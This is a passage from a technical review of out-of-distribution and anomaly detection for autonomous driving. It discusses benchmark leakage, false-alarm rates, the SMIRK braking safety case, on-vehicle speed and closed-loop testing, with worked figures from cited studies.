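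The choice of list can change a score greatly. Henriksson and colleagues recorded an extreme case in 2022. They tested detectors attached to classifiers of small photographs, with three sets of unfamiliar images. One detector, ODIN, changes the input slightly and rescales the softmax before computing its score. These are its AUROC values, in percent, for two of the networks:

| Unfamiliar images | VGG16 | WRN-28 |
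|---|---|---|
| Photographs of other objects | 86.5 | 89.1 |
| Photographs of house numbers | 88.2 | 83.5 |
| Random noise | 5.5 | 99.8 |

With VGG16, ODIN almost always gave noise a lower anomaly score than a familiar photograph. Tests on the two sets of photographs alone would have given no reason to expect this. A car is unlikely to meet an object that looks like pure noise, but the example shows that similar results on two test sets can be a poor predictor of the result on a third.

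### Partial remedies

Secret test objects are unknown to the developers as well as to the model. Hiding the labels alone doesn't keep the objects secret if the images are public, as they are for RoadObstacle21. In a stricter test, the organisers would also keep the images private and run software that developers submit. Even then, the objects become less secret as developers learn from each published score, and the test includes only objects the testers could think of.

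Holding out whole categories of objects during tuning simulates failing to think of them. DriveOSS has six groups of unknown objects, such as furniture, tools and personal belongings, but gives every unknown object the same label, so researchers would first have to add group labels. They could then tune a detector with five groups, test it on the sixth and repeat this for each group. Suppose the detection rate is 90% when all six groups are available for tuning, but averages 70% on the held-out groups and is 45% on the worst. The 20-point drop indicates how much the first result depended on someone having thought of the right group. The worst group's rate is probably the more cautious guide, since an object outside all six groups may be even more unusual.

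Using tests from independent teams reduces the influence of any one team's imagination. *Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation* (Rai, Cermelli and colleagues, 2023) collects results that show how large that influence can be. JSRNet, a detector based on partial reconstruction of the image, had an AP of 94.4% on RoadAnomaly but 33.6% on RoadAnomaly21, although the second collection grew out of the first. Another detector, DenseHybrid, scored 31.4% on the first and 78.0% on the second. Neither collection is harder for every detector, though differences in labelling and scoring may explain part of these gaps.

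Several independent lists also allow a rough prediction. If the lists are interchangeable draws from all the lists that people might make, the chance that the next one gives a worse result than all $k$ earlier ones is

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

Rai and colleagues tested their own detector, Mask2Anomaly, on five datasets, and its worst FPR95 was 14.6%. By this rule, a sixth dataset would have a one-in-six chance of giving a worse result. The real chance may be higher, because the five datasets share images and sources and so count as fewer than five independent lists. The rule also doesn't estimate how much worse the sixth result could be, and it doesn't cover objects that no author would list.

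Objects that fleets encounter by chance come closest to random draws, but the way a fleet selects its recordings can bias the sample. If cars save images only when the detector raises an alarm, the record contains none of the objects that the detector missed. The cars also need to save images after other triggers, such as sudden braking, and a random sample of ordinary frames for people to check. If annotators find 80 unforeseen objects in that random sample and the detector flagged 60 of them, its detection rate is 75% on objects that nobody chose for a test.

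Reichenbächer and colleagues want to collect representative data from customers' cars. Storage and bandwidth are limited and personal data must be protected, so they reduce each drive to a sequence of standard actions, such as a lane change, with equations for the movements. This suits their project, which focuses on the behaviour of road users. But a sofa on the road would probably appear in such a record only as an unexplained swerve, because none of the standard actions describes it. Fleet operators who want to find new objects need to save at least some raw images.

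Developers continue the search after release by monitoring cars in use. ISO added a clause on this to the 2022 edition. As Reichenbächer and colleagues describe it, cars might record scenarios in which an emergency system reacted, the driver unexpectedly took over, or the car gave up the trip and moved to a safer state. Once developers have analysed such a scenario, it moves from the unknown areas to the known ones.

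*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) mentions that monitoring can also test the earlier estimate of risk. If the Good-Turing estimate is 7.5%, then in its next 400 encounters a fleet should meet at most about 30 kinds of object that are not in its original record. If it meets 60, the original record was probably not representative. However, a car that misses an object and passes it by luck may not record anything, and some hazards will become known only because a car hit something.

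### Leaks through outlier training

Many detectors learn from example outliers, such as objects cut out of COCO photographs. If the test contains the same kinds of object, the score doesn't show how well the detector handles kinds it wasn't trained on. COCO includes photographs of sofas, so a detector trained with them may flag a sofa in the test only because it learned to flag sofas. Removing test photographs that also appear in the training data doesn't prevent this.

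The method used to make test images can also leak into training. Rai and colleagues trained Mask2Anomaly on Cityscapes images with pasted COCO objects, and Fishyscapes Static also consists of Cityscapes images with pasted objects. Mask2Anomaly had an AP of 95.2% on the hidden images of Fishyscapes Static, compared with 46.0% on the real objects of Fishyscapes LostAndFound. The real objects may be smaller and rarer, so the difference doesn't prove a leak, but it makes the higher score poor evidence of how well the model detects unforeseen objects.

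Tuning a detector on a benchmark's open images can also raise its score on them. Rai and colleagues compared several settings of their outlier training on the 100 open images of Fishyscapes LostAndFound and kept the best. AP on those images ranged from 62.1% to 69.4% depending on one setting, the margin required between known and unknown scores. This tuning may explain a few points of the 23-point fall between the open and hidden images, but not all of it.

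Results also depend on which outliers the researchers happen to use. Rai and colleagues drew two random sets of 300 COCO images and trained two detectors with each. These are the AP scores in percent, apparently on the open validation images:

| Detector and outlier set | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 | Fishyscapes LostAndFound | Fishyscapes Static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Anomaly, set 1 | 95.5 | 92.9 | 69.4 | 90.5 |
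| Mask2Anomaly, set 2 | 92.0 | 92.3 | 69.2 | 85.6 |
| DenseHybrid, set 1 | 53.0 | 66.9 | 56.9 | 52.6 |
| DenseHybrid, set 2 | 60.6 | 79.6 | 48.0 | 54.2 |

Changing the set of outliers used in training raised DenseHybrid's AP by 12.7 points on RoadObstacle21 and lowered it by 8.9 points on Fishyscapes LostAndFound. Mask2Anomaly's scores changed much less, which is an advantage for detecting objects outside the training set. Two sets are too few to measure this variation well, and some of it may come from ordinary differences between training runs. Both sets also came from the same collection, so outliers from a different source might change the results more.

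Outlier training can still be reasonable, but these leaks limit what the resulting score shows. Researchers could list the kinds of object in their outlier set, report separate detection rates for test objects of those kinds and of other kinds, and repeat the training with several outlier sets. Yan and colleagues avoid these leaks in DriveOSS by training every model without outliers. But they set the threshold for open-IoU using unknown objects from the same broad groups as the test objects, so it may suit other objects less well.

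### Can a broad test still count as evidence?

Chan and colleagues write that their benchmark "cannot certify fitness for real-world deployment" and is far too small to represent every possible type of anomaly. Yan and colleagues similarly warn that performance on DriveOSS doesn't establish readiness for deployment, because the dataset covers a limited range of places, sensors and objects. Both groups still consider their benchmarks useful for measuring and improving detectors. These positions are compatible, since a result can change how much we trust a detector without establishing an upper limit on its failures.

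How much it should change our trust depends on how a bad detector would do on the same test. Suppose we can't tell whether a detector is a broad one, which misses 5% of all kinds of object, or a narrow one, which misses 40%. The broad detector has a 20% chance of getting through 31 kinds without a miss. The narrow one's chance depends on the list:

| Narrow detector's miss rate on the listed kinds | Its chance of no misses | A perfect score favours |
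|---|---|---|
| 40%, because the list is a random sample | About 1 in 8 million | The broad detector, by over a million to one |
| 10%, because the list has mostly easy objects | 3.8% | The broad detector, by about 5 to 1 |
| 0%, because the developers trained for this list | 100% | The narrow detector, by about 5 to 1 |

In the second case, the hand-picked list is badly biased and the upper bound of 9.2% is invalid, but the test still provides useful evidence. In the third, a perfect score is a reason for suspicion. Secret objects and independent authors make the third case less likely, so they are useful even though they can't supply an object nobody has thought of.

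Failures are easier to interpret than successes. A detector that repeatedly misses ladders in daylight has a serious weakness, no matter how the testers chose ladders, and they can reject it without claiming anything about other objects.

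## Does a better benchmark score make the car safer?

A better benchmark score makes the car safer only if the car can act on the detector's alarms. Road benchmarks usually evaluate only the anomaly score. In a car, that score has to exceed a threshold to raise an alarm, the alarm has to reach software that can brake or steer, and the manoeuvre has to prevent a collision without causing another one.

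A car travelling at 70 km/h towards a sofa 60 metres ahead needs about 32 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s², so it has to start braking within 1.5 seconds. A detector that first flags the sofa at 40 metres leaves only 0.4 seconds, and one that first flags it at 30 metres is too late for the car to stop. Pixel scores barely reflect this difference. The sofa fills 16 times as many pixels at 15 metres as at 60, so the detection rate depends mostly on frames in which the car can no longer stop.

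*Observe Before You Alert* (2026) measures timing directly by testing a driver-alert system on 2,211 simulated clips that all end in a collision. It reports how many clips have an alert and how long before the collision the first alert comes. The average lead time covers only clips with an alert, so a system that reacts only to obvious dangers may seem to warn early. A system that alerted constantly would do well on both measures. The paper acknowledges that the burden of false alerts can't be estimated without collision-free clips.

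An alarm about an object outside the car's path is also of little use. The planning software could ignore alarms outside the planned path, but then better detection of roadside objects would improve the benchmark score without changing how the car drives. Ignoring everything off the path is risky, though, because a deer beside the road may walk onto it.

### How many false alarms an hour?

A camera that records 10 frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour. If 0.1% of them cause a false alarm, the car gets 36 false alarms an hour, or one every 100 seconds, which is too often for it to brake hard each time. We can't convert pixel error rates in the same way, because falsely flagging 0.1% of pixels could mean a small patch in every frame or a large one in a few frames.

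Requiring several frames in a row to agree lowers the number of false alarms, but the size of the effect depends on their cause. Random noise rarely repeats in the same place, whereas a manhole cover can cause an alarm in frame after frame. In both columns of this table, 0.1% of single frames cause a false alarm:

| Frames that must agree | False alarms per hour if frames are independent | False alarms per hour if each lasts ten frames on average |
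|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 3.6 |
| 2 in a row | 0.036 | 3.2 |
| 3 in a row | 0.000036 | 2.9 |

The right-hand column counts consecutive alarms as one. There, the three-frame rule removes only a fifth of the false alarms.

The rule also delays correct alarms. Waiting for three frames instead of one adds at least 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 70 km/h travels 4 metres. The delay is longer for objects that the detector flags only some of the time. If it flags a distant sofa in half the frames, independently each time, it takes 2 frames on average to get the first flag and 14 to get three in a row. The extra 1.2 seconds would use up most of the 1.5 seconds available in the earlier example.

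*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) tests monitors that estimate the risk of a collision in the next three seconds. They are not OOD detectors, but they face the same trade-off between detecting more dangers and raising fewer false alarms. The paper counts several alarms about the same harmless situation as one false alarm. Its RiskMonitor-G monitor detected only 34% to 54% of collision episodes at one false alarm every two minutes, and 71% to 84% at one every 30 seconds.

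That test used 50 minutes of driving, which is too short to measure a rate such as one false alarm an hour. If false alarms occur independently, 50 minutes without any would show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 3.6 an hour. The DriveOSS test drives add up to about six minutes, so by the same calculation, the rate could be nearly 30 an hour even if those drives had no false alarms.

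A monitor can reach a high detection rate by raising an alarm almost all the time. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested monitors in the CARLA driving simulator on planned paths that would cause a collision. Without calibration, two vision-language models caught 4.6% and 39.1% of the unsafe frames. One calibrated version caught nearly all of them but raised an alarm on at least 95.6% of the safe frames.

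### When an alarm cancels the braking

The harm a false alarm does depends on how the car responds. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. SMIRK is an emergency-braking system for pedestrians that runs in the driving simulator ESI Pro-SiVIC. When its radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If the network finds one, an OOD detector checks whether the supposed pedestrian resembles the training data, and SMIRK brakes only if it does.

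An OOD alarm in SMIRK therefore prevents braking instead of causing it. This is meant to avoid "ghost braking", such as braking for a traffic cone that the network mistakes for a person. Borg and colleagues consider ghost braking potentially fatal because the driver has no chance to counteract it. They leave obstacles other than people to other systems in the car.

The OOD detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs familiar images better than unfamiliar ones, so a large error counts as an anomaly. When Borg and colleagues gave it the whole camera image, the background affected the error more than the objects did, so they used only the area around the supposed pedestrian. They also switched it off for objects closer than 10 metres, where it couldn't reliably tell pedestrians from cylinders. Once the detector rejects an object, SMIRK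 keeps rejecting it, whatever later frames show.

A separate team tested the finished network on images that the developers had not used:

| | Without OOD detector | With OOD detector |
|---|---|---|
| False positives within 80 m | 330 (0.21% of images) | 23 (0.015%) |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | 165 (0.18% of images) | 2,927 (3.2%) |

SMIRK's requirements allow false positives in up to 0.1% of images and missed pedestrians in up to 7%, and it meets both limits only with the OOD detector. But within 80 metres, the detector removed 2,762 correct detections along with 307 false positives, or about nine for every false positive.

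A single simulated person, a male construction worker, accounts for 2,546 of the 2,762 lost detections. The only other people in the images are a woman in business clothes and a child, so the results for men are results for him alone. He probably looks too different from the figures in the training data, two men and a woman in casual or business clothes. On the developers' own test images, which showed two other figures, the OOD detector had removed only 20 correct detections. Discarding detections of construction workers would be a serious fault in a real car, because they often work on the road.

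Another requirement allows SMIRK to miss a pedestrian in at most one frame in 99% of five-frame sequences. With the OOD detector, it missed pedestrians in more than one frame in 2.3% of the sequences. Borg and colleagues count this as a pass because the limit in their results table is 3%, but the written requirement allows only 1%.

In 25 simulated drives with pedestrians, SMIRK braked at the first possible moment every time but still hit the pedestrian twice. In one collision, the pedestrian started 20 metres from a car driving at 16 metres per second and ran towards it. In 13 other simulated drives, with cubes, cones and other shapes, SMIRK never braked. Only four of the pedestrian tests used the construction worker. A detector that wrongly rejects him in about 4% of frames has an 86% chance of accepting him in the first frame of all four tests, so they could easily miss the problem.

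The safety case applies only to a single-lane rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic, at most one upright pedestrian and a maximum speed of 70 km/h. Nothing appears in the simulator unless a script puts it there, so the false positive rate is a poor predictor of the rate on real roads. The camera network runs only when the radar reports an imminent collision, so SMIRK's 0.1% limit on false positives doesn't mean 36 ghost brakings an hour. The OOD detector rejected every cube and pyramid, so the 23 remaining false positives were pedestrians whose predicted boxes fitted badly. Borg and colleagues point out that the car should brake in those cases.

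### Speed on the car's own computer

An accurate result is of little use if it comes too late. SAFe takes 7.7 seconds to process one image, and a car at 70 km/h travels 150 metres in that time.

In July 2026, de Martino and colleagues made a much faster version of PixOOD for the Jetson AGX Orin, a computer for vehicles and robots. The original code took 235 milliseconds per frame, mostly because one step ran on the main processor instead of the graphics processor. Moving that step cut the time to 62 milliseconds. Compiling the whole program for the hardware cut it to 13 milliseconds, or 75 frames a second, compared with their target of 25. These times don't include loading and preparing the image.

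PixOOD's reported speed and its best accuracy come from different settings. It reached an AP of 87.46% on LostAndFound with images 2,048 pixels wide, but ran at 75 frames a second with images only 640 pixels wide. An obstacle that covers 100 pixels in the larger image covers about 10 in the smaller one, a small part of the 14-by-14-pixel patches that the network processes. De Martino and colleagues measured the effect of image size on railway scenes with artificial obstacles. With DINOv2 features, AP was 43.6% at a width of 1,792 pixels and 39.5% at 640. With DINOv3, it fell from 56.8% to 10.6%, so the version that was more accurate at the larger size was much less accurate at the size meant for the vehicle.

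An OOD detector also takes computing time away from the perception model that it monitors. Yuhas and Easwaran (2023), in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, therefore designed the two together. They used a Jetson Nano, a small computer that has to run the object detector and the OOD detector one after the other. Larger input images can make either network more accurate, but they also make it slower, and the system discards any result that misses its deadline. Unlike in SMIRK, an OOD alarm triggers the brakes. They searched for the design with the lowest risk,

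$$R = 3\,P(\text{missed hazard}) + P(\text{needless braking})$$

where a missed hazard has three times the weight because it can lead to a head-on collision, whereas needless braking can cause a rear-end one.

The test used CARLA images with artificial rain and counted anything above 10% rain as out-of-distribution. With 250 milliseconds per frame, the lowest risk using the object detector alone was 0.634. Adding the OOD detector and reducing the object detector's input from 192 to 160 pixels a side lowered the risk to 0.210, with about the same processor use. This is a 67% reduction. The paper gives 42.3%, which is the difference between the two risk values. No design was feasible with 200 milliseconds per frame, and allowing 333 milliseconds didn't lower the risk further because accuracy was then the limit.

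A car with the lowest-risk design could still be undriveable. Yuhas and Easwaran report that most of the remaining risk comes from needless braking, which implies that needless braking occurs in more than 10% of the test frames. At four frames a second, that would be over 1,500 brake commands an hour. Normal driving would probably produce fewer, because eight of the ten rain levels in the dataset count as out-of-distribution. Yuhas and Easwaran warn that the risk values are valid only if the test data have the same mix of cases as the road.

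A bad fallback plan can also make the car unsafe, even when the detector correctly flags a hazard. For example, braking may be the wrong response on a level crossing. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) points out that an earlier system, AESOP, plans a route to a hand-picked fallback position without considering whether the route is safe. The paper proposes using a vision-language model to find a suitable fallback position, and a planner that avoids dangerous areas on the way.

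### Fewer errors, but fewer pixels

The car could discard the doubtful parts of its segmentation and continue with the rest instead of braking. *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2024) measures how much would be left. It tests three segmentation models trained on Cityscapes, rejecting pixels whose class probabilities are too far, by Mahalanobis distance, from those of correctly labelled training pixels. It defines risk as 1 minus the IoU of the remaining pixels, and coverage as the share of labelled pixels that still have a prediction. Its example safety requirement is a risk of at most 15% with a coverage of at least 50%.

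The table shows the coverage at 15% risk, in percent. Two of the models are versions of DeepLab that use different networks, MobileNet and ResNet, to extract features:

| Test images | PSPNet | DeepLab, MobileNet | DeepLab, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes validation | 99.19 | 98.18 | 98.67 |
| KITTI-360 validation (Karlsruhe) | 86.19 | 46.36 | 93.48 |
| A2D2 (south-east Germany) | 0.27 | 0.01 | 42.66 |
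| BDD100K, United States | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| BDD100K, Israel | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

On the BDD100K images, meeting the risk limit would mean discarding more than 99% of the pixels, leaving the car with almost no information about the road. Even the best model would need a risk limit of 28.6% to keep half the pixels. PSPNet had the best IoU on the Cityscapes validation images, but the ResNet version of DeepLab did better on the four other sets. Someone who chose a model by its Cityscapes score would therefore have picked the worse of the two for those sets.

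Differences in cameras and labelling explain part of the drop. In some BDD100K images the camera doesn't face forwards, and A2D2 divides some classes more finely than Cityscapes does. But the results are optimistic in one respect, because Henriksson and colleagues tried 60 thresholds on every image, covering that image's own range of distances, which they acknowledge a car couldn't do while driving. On several datasets, a stricter threshold even raised PSPNet's risk because it removed correct pixels instead of wrong ones.

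Coverage also doesn't show where the missing pixels are. Losing 5% of the image may not matter if those pixels lie along the edges of buildings, but it does if they show a child. Rejecting a prediction only marks an area as uncertain, and Henriksson and colleagues suggest that the car should then proceed with caution.

### From recorded images to a closed loop

In 2026, researchers compared nine OOD detectors on simulated and real driving images, using artificial weather and adversarial attacks (small changes designed to mislead a network). They measured AUROC, the area under the precision-recall curve, F1 and computing time. Detectors that compare distances between features were the most consistent, closely followed by those that estimate how common an input is. Methods that reconstruct the image, as SMIRK's does, were less reliable. These results are useful for choosing a detector, but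 they can't show whether the car would stop in time, because the next frame in a recording is the same whatever the detector does.

In a closed-loop test, the system's output moves the car, which changes what the camera records next. In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) compared closed-loop tests with tests on recorded images for three networks that predict steering angles. They generated 90 scenarios in the simulator PreScan. For the recorded test, they compared each network's predictions with the correct angles for a fixed series of images and accepted an average error below 2.5 degrees. For the closed-loop test, they let the network steer and required the car to stay within about a metre of the lane's centre.

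The two tests disagreed in 41, 57 and 54 of the 90 scenarios. In 150 of these 152 disagreements, the network passed the recorded test and failed the closed-loop one. In one case, its error was below 1 degree in every image, but the car still drifted more than 1.5 metres from the centre because small errors added up. This could not happen in the recorded test because every image showed the car in the correct position.

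The number of disagreements depends on the two limits. Ul Haq and colleagues matched them by calculating how far a constant steering error would move a car at 30 km/h in 2.7 seconds. A faster car would drift farther. But the limits don't explain all the disagreements, because the rank correlation between steering error and distance from the centre, which doesn't depend on them, was also below 0.5 for all three networks. The researchers also looked for conditions, such as straight roads, in which the recorded test would be enough. Their best rule for predicting agreement was right only 71% of the time.

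Steering networks act on every frame, so these disagreement rates probably don't apply directly to OOD detectors, which should rarely intervene. But an alarm still changes what happens next. If the car slows down after a weak alarm, the detector gets more frames of the sofa before the car reaches it. A recorded test would miss this benefit, as well as the harm if a false alarm made the car stop in fast traffic.

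Recorded tests can also make a system look worse than it is. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a driving model trained further in closed-loop simulation had a collision-free rate of 53.4% in a test without feedback, compared with 76.5% for a version trained without feedback. The paper suggests this may be because the simulator carries out only the first point of each planned path, while the test scores the whole path.

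Researchers could measure what a detector contributes by driving the same routes with and without it. *AutoAgent0* (2026) keeps the driving model fixed, adds a monitor and a recovery system, and tests the monitor on 160 simulated routes, each familiar route paired with an unfamiliar version. Researchers can use the pairs to check whether a monitor helps on unfamiliar routes and whether it interferes on familiar ones.

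Collisions are rare, so they are a weak basis for comparison on their own. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) tested ways of choosing which parts of the camera image an object detector should examine, using 155 CARLA routes with three versions of the traffic on each. It counted a collision as preventable only if the need to brake arose early enough, which at 70 km/h means at least 3.6 seconds before impact. In 465 runs per method, the best method had 2 preventable collisions and the worst had 8. If two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time. Researchers would need nearly 1,000 independent runs per method to have an 80% chance of confirming a real difference of that size. The paper also counts missed braking and unnecessary hard braking, which are probably more common and so easier to compare in a test of this size.
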